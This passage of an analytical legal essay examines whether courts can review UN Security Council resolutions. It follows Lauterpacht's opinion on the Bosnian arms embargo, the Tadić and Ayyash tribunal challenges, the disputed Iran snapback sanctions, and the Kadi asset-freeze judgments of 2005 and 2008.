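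Lauterpacht also found no defect in the resolution as the Council had adopted it. Three members had called Yugoslavia's consent to the embargo essential, but a Chapter VII measure needs no state's consent. He accepted that the Court could not substitute its own view for the Council's on what threatens peace or what political steps to take. But he insisted that the Court had some power of review and was "entitled, indeed bound" to hold UN organs to their own rules in cases properly before it.

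Lauterpacht's main argument concerned Article 103, on which the Court had relied in the 1992 Lockerbie order. That article ranks the Charter only above other treaties. The ban on genocide appears in a treaty but also exists independently as jus cogens, one of the few rules of international law from which no state or treaty may depart. Jus cogens ranks above both treaties and custom, so Article 103 cannot make a resolution override it. Lauterpacht thought the opposite view was obviously unacceptable, because it would let the Council require states to take part in genocide.

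The Council had not ordered anyone to support genocide, so Lauterpacht had to show that the arms embargo conflicted with the ban on genocide through its effects. The Bosnian Serbs could draw on the Yugoslav army's stocks, the output of Serbian arms factories and weapons smuggled up the Danube. The Bosnian Muslims had none of these. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the UN's human rights rapporteur and a former Polish prime minister, had reported in November 1992 that this imbalance contributed to the intensity of ethnic cleansing, and the General Assembly had copied his sentence into a resolution. Lauterpacht concluded that the Council had in effect called on UN members, "albeit unknowingly and assuredly unwillingly", to give some support to genocide.

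In strict logic, he wrote, the embargo had then ceased to bind anyone as far as Bosnia was concerned. States could ignore it, although they had no duty to send weapons. He would not have ordered this, because he admitted that one could dispute whether the embargo had caused the imbalance, whether the imbalance had contributed to the killing, and whether a resolution becomes void when its effects come to violate jus cogens. He would only have declared that, as between the two parties, the embargo's continuing validity was "a matter of doubt requiring further consideration by the Security Council".

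Lauterpacht's argument about rank is hard to fault, but the causal link between the embargo and genocide is its weak point. The embargo did not order anyone to kill, and the British and French governments defended it on the ground that more weapons would mean more deaths. The Court's final judgment in the case, in 2007, also undercut the factual premise, because it found genocide proved only at Srebrenica in July 1995, almost two years after Lauterpacht wrote. The embargo was still in force that month, however, so his question remains.

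Little followed in practice. Lauterpacht had noted that Bosnia could have avoided the procedural obstacle by suing other parties to the Genocide Convention for failing to prevent genocide. In November 1993 Bosnia announced that it would sue Britain over the embargo, but dropped the plan a month later. The United States stopped enforcing the embargo at sea a year after that, and the Council agreed to lift it only in November 1995, after the warring parties had agreed on peace terms at Dayton. The idea that jus cogens limits the Council survived, and the lower court of the European Union used it in 2005 to test the sanctions against Kadi.

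### Tadić: a defendant disputes his court's existence

In May 1993, the Council had also used Chapter VII to create the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in The Hague. The first man to stand trial there was Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had run a café near Prijedor. Prosecutors accused him of murdering and beating Muslims in the district's villages and prison camps.

Before the trial, Tadić's lawyers argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court. The Charter does not mention such a power, and governments could have created the tribunal by treaty. They also doubted that a political body could create an independent court, and relied on an accused person's human right to a tribunal "established by law".

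On 10 August 1995 the Trial Chamber refused to rule on this question. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on the Defence Appeals* (2012) records the judges as saying that they were not a constitutional court "set up to scrutinise the actions of organs of the United Nations". They took the tribunal's jurisdiction to mean only the crimes, places, dates and persons that the Council had assigned to it.

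Tadić appealed. In *Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic* (1995), the Appeals Chamber held on 2 October, by four votes to one, that it could consider his argument, and then rejected it unanimously. The majority reasoned that every court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction. A tribunal that had not been lawfully created would have no jurisdiction at all, so the trial judges had defined jurisdiction too narrowly. The majority presented its examination as incidental, because it needed an answer only to know whether it could try Tadić. It also denied that the question was too political for judges.

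The judges then held that the Charter does not leave the Council "unbound by law", since it gives the Council specific powers and ties them to the UN's Purposes and Principles. The Council has wide discretion in finding a threat to the peace, but that discretion has limits. The judges did not have to decide where those limits lay, because there had been armed conflict in the former Yugoslavia long before the Council acted.

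The judges held that Article 41 gave the Council the power to create a court, because its list of measures is open and a tribunal with which all states must cooperate fits its general description. Tadić's lawyers objected that the Council could not delegate judicial powers it did not have. The judges answered that the Council was using a court to restore peace, not delegating any powers. They noted that the General Assembly had created a peacekeeping force in 1956 although it has no army, and had earlier set up a tribunal for staff disputes. They also held that the Council was entitled to judge whether prosecutions would bring peace, and that a poor result would not make the measure unlawful.

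The phrase "established by law" was harder to interpret because the world has no parliament, so the judges could not read it as requiring legislation. They took it to mean that the tribunal must offer the full guarantees of a fair trial, and they found these in its founding statute and its rules of procedure. Georges Abi-Saab of Egypt, who had reservations about other parts of the decision, wrote in his *Separate Opinion of Judge Abi-Saab on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal* (1995) that he "totally" shared its analysis of this ground. Judge Li Haopei of China was the only judge to dissent on the power to review. The tribunal convicted Tadić in 1997, and his final sentence was twenty years.

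### Judges whose posts depend on the answer

A court that reviews the decision that created it has strong reasons to uphold that decision. If Tadić had won, the judges would have abolished their own posts and stopped the prosecution of the war's worst crimes. Such a ruling would also be logically awkward, because judges who find that their court does not legally exist seem to lose the authority to say so. No tribunal that the Council created has ever ruled its own creation unlawful, which is consistent with the objection.

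But refusing to review the tribunal's legality serves the same interest, since under the Trial Chamber's approach Tadić would also have gone to trial, without an answer to his argument. The Appeals Chamber at least published reasons that outsiders could criticize, and it made the tribunal's legality depend on fair procedure, which later defendants could invoke against it. There was also no obvious alternative forum. When Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, challenged the tribunal's legality before a Dutch court in 2001, the court declared that it had no jurisdiction. The Council or the General Assembly could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but neither did.

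The tribunal's later conduct supports the objection more strongly than the 1995 decision does. Its judges, who write their own rules of procedure, amended them to define a challenge to jurisdiction narrowly. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, the Appeals Chamber then rejected every challenge that fell outside the new definition. In 2006 it applied a Council resolution about one judge's term of office but expressly declined to assume any competence over the resolution's validity.

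### Lebanon: the refusal in Ayyash

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon tried the men accused of the Beirut bombing of 14 February 2005, which killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri and others. Lebanon had asked for such a court and signed a draft agreement with the UN, but never ratified it. On 30 May 2007 the Council decided in resolution 1757 that if Lebanon did not ratify the agreement by 10 June, its provisions would enter into force anyway. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained. Lawyers for Salim Ayyash and his three co-accused, who were at large, argued that there had been no threat to international peace and that the Council had used Chapter VII to get around Lebanon's constitution.

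On 24 October 2012 the Appeals Chamber unanimously dismissed the appeals and held, by four votes to one, that it had no power to review the resolution. Neither the tribunal's statute nor the Charter grants that power, and the governments at San Francisco had defeated attempts to give it even to the International Court of Justice. The majority also saw no standard to apply. Because the Charter does not define a threat to the peace and the Council need not give reasons, an outside court could only speculate about whether the Council had judged correctly. The majority considered the choice of measure political as well. It added that the trial judges had been wrong to discuss the legality of the tribunal after holding that they could not review it.

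It rejected *Tadić* on two grounds. First, the 1995 decision had relied on advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, which UN organs had requested and which did not bind them. Second, a finding of invalidity would have ended every case before the tribunal, so the majority did not consider such review incidental.

The second ground is better because it identifies something the Appeals Chamber in *Tadić* had played down. Incidental review in a dispute between states deprives one party of a defence, but when a tribunal rules that the resolution creating it is invalid, it ends the Council's measure. This shows how serious such a ruling would be, but not that an accused person must go without a ruling. The argument from missing standards proves less than the majority wanted. It supports deference to the Council in doubtful cases, but *Tadić* had shown that judges can defer and still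 check for an obvious excess of power.

The presiding judge, David Baragwanath of New Zealand, dissented on this point. He wrote that the Charter gives the Council its power and therefore limits that power, and that a criminal court must decide every arguable defence, including that the Council had no authority to create the court. He answered the logical puzzle by reasoning that a court whose creation is in dispute has authority in fact until somebody decides otherwise, which is enough for it to hear the challenge. He then upheld the resolution, so the accused would have lost on his approach as well. In 2020 the tribunal convicted Ayyash in his absence.

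### Iran: are the sanctions in force at all?

Since September 2025 the Council's members have disagreed about whether its sanctions on Iran exist. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council suspended its sanctions in resolution 2231. Under a procedure known as snapback, if a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They include a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and a ban on arms deals (Siasat, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

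Iran, Russia and China deny that the snapback took legal effect. The Russian envoy, Vasily Nebenzya, maintains that it never took place and that the 1737 Committee, which oversees the Iran sanctions, is "illegitimate", according to *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, a report by the Iranian agency Mehr News. Iran argues, in a letter that the Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* summarises, that the three European states had broken the deal and so had no standing to use its procedure. Iran, Russia and China add that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that every restriction ended with it. But under its own terms the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned, so the dispute depends on whether the European notification was valid.

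A snapback has failed before. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger one although it had left the deal two years earlier. Nearly all the other Council members, including the three European states, replied that it no longer had standing, and the sanctions did not return. That near-unanimous response settled the question. The Council's members are now divided, and each government acts on its own reading. Britain's ambassador calls the sanctions "binding on each and every UN member state", and the European Union reimposed its own measures within days of the snapback.

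On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the mandate of the experts who were to monitor the sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two governments had already rejected all eight candidates for the panel, and that the committee has no chair and cannot work. Siasat mentions that Western governments could instead run a monitoring team outside the Council, as they did after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea.

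Neither report mentions a court case over the restoration, but this is weak evidence that there is none, since news from New York would seldom cover a claim by one company with a frozen account. A listed company would most likely sue in a national or European court, where it could challenge the implementing measure and argue that the UN sanctions behind it had lapsed. The judges might avoid deciding whether they had lapsed by holding that the European Union can impose sanctions on its own authority. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. That Court's presumption that resolutions are valid would help less than usual. Although it protects resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, the sanctions came back through a notification and the passing of thirty days, without a new resolution to which the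 presumption could apply.

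## Kadi, 2001–2005: the sanctions listing and the first court defeat

In December 2001, Yassin Abdullah Kadi asked a European court to lift a UN asset freeze, at first without success. People still use this route today. Kadi, from Jeddah, worked for an architecture firm in Chicago as a young man. In 1992 he founded the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity for famine relief and education, and gave it millions of dollars of his own. American officials believed that the charity had also paid for fighters and terrorists in Bosnia and elsewhere, and on 12 October 2001 the US Treasury froze his American assets. Kadi has always denied supporting terrorism.

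Five days later the 1267 Committee put Kadi on its list. On 19 October the European Commission added his name to the annex of a regulation of the European Community, the part of the Union that then made its laws on trade and money. The Treasury had written to tell him he could ask it to reconsider, and in 2004 it explained its refusal in a twenty-page memorandum. The Committee and the Commission gave him no reasons, and the European entry consisted of his name in three spellings and the words "Jeddah, Saudi Arabia".

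The regulation froze all of Kadi's funds in the Community and forbade anyone there to make money available to him, directly or indirectly. A tenant who paid him rent or a partner who sent him a dividend would have broken the law. In May 2002 the EU Council replaced it with Regulation 881/2002, which also covered economic resources, meaning assets other than cash that a listed person could turn into money, goods or services. According to the Court of First Instance's *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), he complained that he could no longer manage his business and that the listing had ruined his reputation. Britain and Switzerland had also frozen his money under national orders.

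At first only the Committee could release funds, case by case, for humanitarian need. In March 2003 the Community adopted exemptions that the Security Council had allowed in December 2002, covering living costs, legal fees, taxes, insurance and utility bills. A listed person applied to a national authority, which could release the money if the Committee did not object within 48 hours of being notified. Any "extraordinary" expense needed the Committee's express approval. The exemptions allowed a listed person to meet living expenses but not to run a company.

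### The Somali Swedes

The freeze was harsher for people who lived inside the Community. Al Barakaat was a network through which Somalis abroad sent money home to a country without a working banking system. Its Swedish branch, the Al Barakaat International Foundation, was based in Spånga, a suburb of Stockholm. On 7 November 2001 the United States listed the network as a front for al-Qaida and also listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin who worked with it, Abdirisak Aden, Abdulaziz Ali and Ahmed Yusuf. The 1267 Committee listed them two days later, and the Commission did so three days after that.

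The men maintained that they had only sent money to families in Somalia. Sweden's government asked the Americans for evidence only after a public outcry. According to Statewatch's *USA puts three Swedish citizens on UN terrorist list*, Washington replied that it did not need to show any, although material did later reach Stockholm. Swedish members of the European Parliament protested that the UN had listed the men "without a shred" of evidence (Banks, 2002). In 2004 the staff of the American commission on the attacks of 11 September reported that the FBI had been unable to substantiate any link between Al Barakaat and terrorism. The sum at stake for the foundation was small, almost one million Swedish kronor (about €100,000) according to Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations*.

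The three men and the foundation sued in Luxembourg in the Court of First Instance, the lower of the two European Union courts. In May 2002 its President refused to suspend the freeze while the case ran. In August the Committee removed Aden and Ali from its list after Sweden had taken up their case, and the two dropped out of the litigation, while Yusuf and the foundation continued. Export Law Blog's *Yusaf Ahmed Ali Removed from SDN List* (2006) records that the United States took Yusuf off its own list only in August 2006.

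### Asking a government for help

Aden and Ali got off the list because a government argued for them, and the Committee's guidelines of November 2002 allowed no other means of removal. A listed person had to petition the state of his nationality or residence. That state reviewed the file, approached the government that had proposed the listing, and tried to persuade it to support a request for removal. The petitioned state could also go to the Committee alone, but the proposing government could block the request if it sat on the Council. If the Committee's members could not agree, they could pass the matter to the Security Council.

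Kadi first wrote to the Committee directly. He was told that it did not accept representations from individuals and that complaints about national sanctions belonged in the courts. On 1 March 2002 his lawyers wrote to Saudi Arabia's ambassador to the UN but never received an answer. The US Treasury later stated that Saudi Arabia had supported his listing, which may explain why the ambassador did not reply.

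When Kadi challenged the British freeze in London, the government argued that the case was futile unless he also defeated the Community regulation, which applied directly in Britain. He challenged the regulation in Luxembourg, where the EU Council argued that only the Security Council could hear a complaint about its own measures.

### The judgment of 21 September 2005

The Court of First Instance dismissed Kadi's case and the Al Barakaat case on the same day, almost four years after they began, in judgments whose main passages are identical. Before turning to fundamental rights, the five judges asked on their own initiative whether the Community had the power to freeze an individual's money. The EC Treaty, its founding treaty, let it interrupt economic relations with foreign countries. But by May 2002 the Taliban had lost power, and the people on the list were no longer necessarily linked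 to any government. The judges found that power by combining the sanctions articles with Article 308, a clause for filling gaps in the treaty. Statewatch's *First EU court ruling on terrorist lists* notes that they did so "with rather greater hesitation" than for the period of Taliban rule.

In the rest of the judgment, the Court of First Instance argued that Security Council resolutions take precedence over Community law. It reasoned that the member states' duty under the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions prevails over their other treaty obligations, including those under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EC Treaty. The EC Treaty itself also preserved their earlier obligations to other countries. The member states therefore had to disregard any rule of Community law, even a fundamental principle, that stood in the way of a Chapter VII resolution. To support the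 point that Article 103 of the Charter covers resolutions, the judges cited the International Court of Justice's 1992 Lockerbie order, but they did not mention that the order had found this only prima facie.

The Community was a harder case because it was not a UN member and the Charter did not bind it directly. The judges reasoned that the founding states could not give it more power than they had, or escape their Charter duties by creating it. When the states transferred their powers over trade and payments to the Community, it took on those duties too. The Court of Justice had used the same reasoning in 1972 to hold that a world trade agreement bound the Community. The judges concluded that the Community had to implement the resolutions under its own treaty, not under international law. They rejected Kadi's argument that the Community was an independent legal order that had to justify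 its acts by its own rules.

The judges held that they had no authority to question the resolutions, "even indirectly", by the standards of Community law. They reasoned that the Community institutions had copied the Committee's list and had no discretion to change it or to set up a procedure that might change it. If the freeze violated Kadi's rights, the resolutions were the source of the violation, and annulling the regulation would amount to ruling that the Security Council had acted unlawfully.

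The court made one exception, for jus cogens, which Elihu Lauterpacht had already ranked above Security Council resolutions in the Bosnian case. A resolution that breached jus cogens, "however improbable that may be", would bind neither the member states nor the Community. The court therefore tested Kadi's three complaints against jus cogens alone.

### Property, a hearing and a court

The judges said that if jus cogens protects property at all, it forbids only arbitrary deprivation. They found that the freeze was not arbitrary because it served a vital purpose, it restricted Kadi's use of his money without taking it away, the Security Council reviewed the sanctions every twelve to eighteen months, and a listed person could ask for reconsideration through a government. They also held that the exemptions for living costs showed that the freeze was neither meant to subject anyone to inhuman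 treatment nor had that effect.

Several of these points are weak. The periodic reviews concerned the sanctions as a whole, not whether a particular name belonged on the list, and the "temporary" measure had by then lasted nearly four years. The judges also assessed the rules only as they stood at the time of judgment, as all parties had agreed, so they did not examine the seventeen months before the Community adopted the wider exemptions.

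Kadi accepted that nobody could have warned him before the first freeze, since he might have moved his money, but he claimed a right to be heard afterwards. The judges answered that this right applied only where the authority had a decision to make. The EU Council could not have changed the list whatever he said, so it did not have to hear him. The resolutions gave individuals no right to a hearing before the Committee, and the judges thought it normal in such a procedure for people to be heard through their governments. They conceded that any chance for Kadi to answer the evidence effectively appeared to be "definitively excluded", but held that his fundamental rights did not require the evidence to be disclosed if the Security Council or the Committee considered that there were international security reasons against it.

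The judges treated Saudi Arabia's failure to reply to Kadi as irrelevant because it had nothing to do with the Community. They pointed out that a listed person could sue a national authority that wrongly refused to forward his case. That remedy might help a resident of Stockholm, but Kadi was a Saudi citizen living in Jeddah, and his own government had not replied to him.

His last complaint was that no court could examine the case against him. The judges could check whether the EU Council had followed the correct procedure, whether the regulation matched the resolutions, and whether Kadi was the man on the list, which nobody disputed. They could not check the evidence or ask whether he posed a threat, because they regarded that as a political assessment reserved for the Security Council. To that extent, they wrote, "there is no judicial remedy available to the applicant".

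The Court of First Instance held that the lack of a court to review Kadi's listing did not breach jus cogens. It reasoned that the right of access to a court is not absolute, since governments can limit it in an emergency and foreign states and international organisations enjoy immunity from suit. It considered the Committee's procedure another reasonable way to protect Kadi's rights. On immunity, it relied on *Waite and Kennedy*, a 1999 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about workers who could not sue the European Space Agency in Germany. Those workers, however, could take their claim to an appeals board independent of the agency, while Kadi depended on a government to raise his case with the committee that had listed him.

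### What can be said for the ruling

A sanctions list works only if every state freezes the assets of the people on it. If a court in Luxembourg could remove names by European standards, courts elsewhere could do so by theirs, and a terrorist financier would need to find only one lenient jurisdiction. Annulment might not have helped Kadi for long either. As the Commission argued, the twenty-five member states would still have had a UN obligation to freeze his assets, and each would have had to do so separately. The judges also had to apply the Charter as written, and the governments at San Francisco had refused to let even the International Court of Justice review Security Council decisions, as Kadi wanted a regional court to do.

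The judges' theory depended on the Community having no choice about the names, so it did not protect freezes that the Union decided for itself. Consistent with this, in December 2006 the same court annulled a freeze against an Iranian opposition group because the EU Council had chosen the name and therefore owed the group reasons and a hearing. The judges acknowledged that Kadi had no remedy because the Security Council had not thought it advisable to set up an independent court.

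### A power denied, then claimed

The exception for jus cogens is hard to reconcile with the reasoning before it. The judges had just held that the Charter put Chapter VII resolutions beyond their jurisdiction, and nothing in the Charter or the EC Treaty restored that jurisdiction for the gravest cases. If a European ruling on fundamental rights would damage the uniformity of the sanctions, so would one on jus cogens. Britain had been on the winning side, but it later asked the Court of Justice to set this part of the judgment aside.

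There is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. The court declined to review the resolutions because they were binding, but a resolution that breaches jus cogens does not bind, so the obstacle to review disappears. This reasoning, however, would allow more review than the judges wanted. They had also written that the Security Council must use its sanctions powers in compliance with international law, particularly the UN's purposes and principles, which include respect for human rights. If breaching a legal limit deprives a resolution of its force, they needed to explain why only a breach of jus cogens had that effect. They did not, and the choice decided the case, because Kadi's complaints were much stronger under ordinary human rights law.

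### Where did the content of jus cogens come from?

Lawyers broadly agree that jus cogens forbids genocide, slavery and torture, but there is no such agreement that it protects property or guarantees a hearing. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on which the judges relied, defines a rule of jus cogens as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation. The judges did not show that states had accepted any of Kadi's three rights in this way. For property, they cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is a General Assembly resolution. States later adopted two human rights covenants to turn the declaration into binding law, and neither contains a general right to property. The judges also quoted the International Court of Justice on "intransgressible" principles, but that court was describing the laws of war, in an opinion on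 nuclear weapons, and had declined to say whether those rules were jus cogens.

The same problem is more serious in the passage on access to a court. The judges observed that states may suspend this right in a public emergency. Jus cogens, by definition, allows no derogation. The natural conclusion was that access to a court, at least in general, lay outside jus cogens, which would have been enough to defeat Kadi's argument on this point. The judges instead treated the right as part of jus cogens and found that the limits on it covered his case.

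The court applied tests similar to those European judges use for ordinary rights, such as whether a restriction was arbitrary, proportionate or justified by a legitimate aim, but with far more deference. This did not help Kadi and may have harmed others. By treating property and fair procedure as part of jus cogens and then finding no breach, the court implied that the highest rules of international law allow a person's assets to be frozen indefinitely on secret evidence, without access to a judge. Refusing any review would have left that question open.

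The judges ordered Kadi to pay most of the other side's costs, and he and the foundation appealed in November 2005. In July 2006 the same court applied its reasoning to two more listed men, Chafiq Ayadi, who lived in Ireland, and Faraj Hassan, who was in prison in Britain, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court added that member states must help listed residents put their case, and may not refuse merely because a resident cannot respond precisely to evidence he has never seen, though this would not have helped Kadi, who was in Jeddah. The 2005 rulings remained the law until the Court of Justice overturned them in September 2008.

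## Kadi, 2008: the Court of Justice annuls the European freeze

Thirteen judges of the Court of Justice heard the appeals of Kadi and the Al Barakaat foundation on 2 October 2007. Spain, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had joined the EU institutions in opposing both appeals. France and the United Kingdom had also sat on the 1267 Committee when it listed Kadi, and neither had blocked the listing.

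In such cases an advocate general, a member of the Court who does not vote, first publishes a reasoned proposal. The advocate general here, the Portuguese law professor Miguel Poiares Maduro, wrote separate opinions on the two appeals and proposed that the Court set aside the 2005 judgments and annul the freeze. His proposal did not bind the judges, but Asharq Al-Awsat noted in its report on it that they follow such opinions in most cases. Poiares Maduro recorded in *Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council & Commission* (2008) that the 1267 Committee had taken Ahmed Yusuf off its list while his appeal was pending. All three Swedish citizens who had sued with the foundation were now free of the sanctions, and the foundation continued its appeal alone.

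### Poiares Maduro's opinion

The *Opinion of Advocate General Poiares Maduro* (2008) on Kadi's appeal starts from *Van Gend en Loos*, the 1963 judgment in which the Court declared that the Community's founding treaty was more than an agreement between states and created a new legal order. Maduro inferred that Community law itself determines how international law takes effect inside the Community. Judges presume that the Community wants to keep its international commitments, and they interpret its laws accordingly. But international law can enter the Community's legal order "only under the conditions set by the constitutional principles of the Community" (paragraph 24).

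Poiares Maduro had two precedents. In 1998 the Court had annulled part of the EU Council's approval of the world trade agreements because a deal on bananas was discriminatory. In 1996, in *Bosphorus*, it had upheld Ireland's seizure of an aircraft that a Turkish company had leased from the Yugoslav state airline. The seizure carried out a UN embargo, and the responsible UN committee had decided that releasing the aircraft would breach the resolution. The Court had still tested the Community regulation against fundamental rights, without suggesting that it lacked the power to do so. Britain replied that the judges had only interpreted the regulation, but Poiares Maduro was not persuaded.

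The remaining question was whether anything in the EC Treaty exempted measures that carry out Security Council resolutions. Britain relied on Article 307, which preserves the member states' earlier treaty obligations and which the Court of First Instance had also used. Poiares Maduro answered in paragraph 31 that this article could not license a departure from human rights and the rule of law, since a state must respect both to join the Union. He also rejected the Commission's suggestion that the case raised a "political question" unsuitable for judges. He argued that courts should look more carefully when the danger seems extraordinary, because governments are then under the most pressure to disregard the rights of people with little political influence.

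Poiares Maduro acknowledged in paragraph 39 that the ruling would have legal effect only inside the Community. Article 103 of the UN Charter and the rules on state responsibility would continue to apply outside it, so the member states might have to answer for a breach of international law. In paragraph 30 he reasoned that they could not solve this by freezing Kadi's assets under their own laws, because national freezes within the scope of Community law would have to respect the same fundamental rights. He thought that member states with seats on the Security Council should use them to prevent decisions that conflict with the Community's core principles.

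He pointed out that the institutions had made extremely serious accusations against Kadi and refused to let any independent tribunal assess them. The sanctions might therefore be disproportionate "or even misdirected", and could still last indefinitely. The Court could not know whether they were, but he considered the mere possibility unacceptable.

### The Grand Chamber's reasoning

The Court ruled on 3 September 2008 and reached the result he had proposed. It publishes neither votes nor dissents, so the public cannot know whether all thirteen judges agreed. NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008) reprints the judgment with its numbered paragraphs.

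Kadi lost on one point. The judges held that the Community had the power to freeze individuals' assets, though they corrected the lower court's reasoning. They found that the treaty's sanctions articles had an implicit objective of making such measures possible through an efficient Community instrument (paragraphs 226 and 227). They added that separate national freezes might disturb the common market. Poiares Maduro had thought the sanctions articles sufficient by themselves.

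The Court began its main argument in paragraph 281. It held that the Community is based on the rule of law, so neither member states nor institutions can avoid review of whether their acts conform to the EC Treaty, the Community's "basic constitutional charter". The judges took this from a 1986 case in which the French Greens had challenged the European Parliament's allocation of campaign funds. They added that an international agreement cannot alter the autonomy of the Community's legal system, and that every Community act must respect human rights to be lawful. In paragraph 285 they concluded that no obligation under an international agreement can prejudice the treaty's constitutional principles, and they made no exception for the UN Charter.

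In paragraphs 286 to 288, the Court of Justice distinguished the regulation from the resolution. It held that it could review only the regulation, as the Community's own act, and had no authority to review the resolution, even against jus cogens. It thus gave up the one power over the Security Council that the Court of First Instance had claimed. A ruling against the regulation, it wrote, would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law.

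The judges then looked for a rule of international law that might still exempt the regulation from review, and found none. They attached special importance to the Security Council's responsibility for peace, but observed in paragraph 298 that the Charter leaves each UN member free to choose how to bring resolutions into its own law. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because members may choose the method but Article 25 of the Charter still requires the result. The judges did show that nothing in the Charter expressly shields a national or Community regulation from review.

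Community law did not offer an exemption either. Article 307 could excuse departures even from treaty rules, such as those on trade, but not from the principles of liberty, democracy and fundamental rights (paragraphs 301 to 304). Even if the UN Charter were one of the Community's own agreements, it would rank above regulations but below the treaty and its general principles, so Kadi's rights would still prevail.

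Several parties argued that the Court should follow the European Court of Human Rights, which in May 2007 had declined to hear complaints about international forces in Kosovo. The judges answered that those complaints concerned acts of the United Nations outside the territory of the states sued, whereas the regulation was the Community's own act. In paragraph 326 they concluded that the Community courts must ensure "in principle the full review" of all Community acts in the light of fundamental rights, including acts that carry out Chapter VII resolutions.

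### What the freeze had violated

The judges decided the cases themselves rather than sending them back to the lower court. They held that the EU Council had "patently" failed to respect the right to be heard and the right to effective judicial review.

The Court accepted much of the governments' argument on the right to be heard. The EU Council did not have to warn Kadi or hear him before the first freeze, and afterwards it could withhold some material for reasons of security or foreign relations. But as far as possible it had to give him the grounds for his listing, at the time or as swiftly as it could afterwards, so that he could answer them and decide whether to sue. The regulation contained no procedure for this, and in almost seven years the EU Council had not told Kadi or the foundation the evidence against them. Kadi had learned more from the US Treasury, which had sent him a memorandum.

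The breach of effective judicial review followed from this, because a person who does not know the accusation cannot contest it in court. The judges had not seen the evidence either. The EU Council maintained that no Community court could examine it and had submitted none, so the judges found in paragraph 351 that they could not review the freeze. For secret material, they referred to "techniques" that protect sources while giving the individual a sufficient measure of procedural justice, an idea taken from *Chahal*, a 1996 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a Sikh activist whom Britain wanted to deport. But they did not describe any such technique, and their own rules had no procedure for closed evidence.

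The Court was more guarded about the right to property, which only Kadi invoked at this stage. It called the freeze a considerable restriction, given its scope and length, but held that fighting terrorism was important enough that freezing the assets of people identified by the Security Council or its committee was not disproportionate in itself. It also took into account the exemptions for living costs and the chance to petition the committee, and concluded that the restriction "might, in principle, be justified". The freeze nevertheless breached Kadi's right to property because he had had no reasonable opportunity to put his case to the authorities. This third breach was therefore also procedural, and the same freeze could have been justified if he had been given reasons and a chance to reply.

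### Three months to cure the defect

The judges annulled the regulation only for Kadi and the foundation, so everyone else stayed on the list. They kept its effects on the two in force for up to three months, because otherwise both could have moved their money before a new regulation was in place. They added in paragraph 374 that the freeze might yet prove justified on the merits. The European Court of Justice's press release, *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (2008), announced the annulment in its headline and explained in its closing paragraph that the freeze would continue for the time being.

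The Commission obtained narrative summaries from the 1267 Committee, sent them to Kadi and the foundation, and invited comments. The foundation replied on 9 November and Kadi on 10 November. On 28 November the Commission relisted both. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1190/2008* (2008), the 101st amendment to the list, entered into force on 3 December, as the three months ran out.

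The regulation gives one sentence of reasons for each. The Commission had "carefully considered" the comments and, given the preventive nature of a freeze, considered the listing justified because of an association with al-Qaida. It did not set out or answer Kadi's comments. It also backdated the relisting to 30 May 2002, partly to protect businesses that had relied on the annulled regulation.

Kadi's assets therefore stayed frozen without interruption. He had gained a statement of the accusations and a right to reply, which was more than European institutions had given him since 2001. In February 2009 he sued again, this time disputing the accusations themselves, and that case lasted until 2013. In December 2009 the Court also annulled the freezes on Chafiq Ayadi and Faraj Hassan on the same grounds, and the EU Council changed its rules so that the Commission had to send reasons to newly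 listed people and consider their replies.

### "So long as": the claim that the UN deserved deference

Under the doctrine of equivalent protection, a court may refrain from reviewing another legal system's acts while that system protects rights to a comparable standard. The doctrine began in Germany with *Solange I* (1974), in which a trading company that had forfeited an export deposit complained that the Community's rules violated the German constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rules, but held that it would test Community law against German fundamental rights so long as (*solange*) the Community had no comparable catalogue of its own. Over the next twelve years, the Court of Justice developed its case law on rights, partly to satisfy national courts such as the German one. In *Solange II* (1986), a dispute over imported mushrooms, the German court held that it would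 no longer carry out that review so long as the Community, and above all the Court of Justice, generally protected fundamental rights to an essentially similar standard.

The European Court of Human Rights adopted a similar rule in 2005 in *Bosphorus*, a Turkish company's case against Ireland. It held that courts should presume a state complies with the European Convention on Human Rights when it merely carries out its obligations as a member of an organisation that protects rights in a comparable way. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection in the particular case was manifestly deficient. The company failed to show this and lost. The seizure originated in the UN embargo, but the judges assessed the protection that the Community offered, which depended largely on the Court of Justice.

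Both sides in the *Kadi* appeal argued in these terms. Kadi maintained that the Court had to review the regulation so long as the UN gave listed people no adequate protection. The Commission replied that the Court must not intervene so long as listed people had an acceptable opportunity to be heard within the UN. Since the 2005 judgments, the Security Council had set up the Focal Point, a Secretariat office that listed people could write to without going through a government.

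The judges first set this reform aside because it came after the regulation and so in principle could not count. This was inconsistent with paragraph 365, where they relied on the same Focal Point as a reason why the freeze on Kadi's property might be justifiable. They also held that the UN procedure could not in any event confer a "generalised immunity", because it was still essentially diplomatic and any Committee member could veto a removal. An applicant could neither argue his own case before the Committee nor send a lawyer, and only his government could submit observations. The Committee did not have to disclose its reasons or evidence, or explain a refusal.

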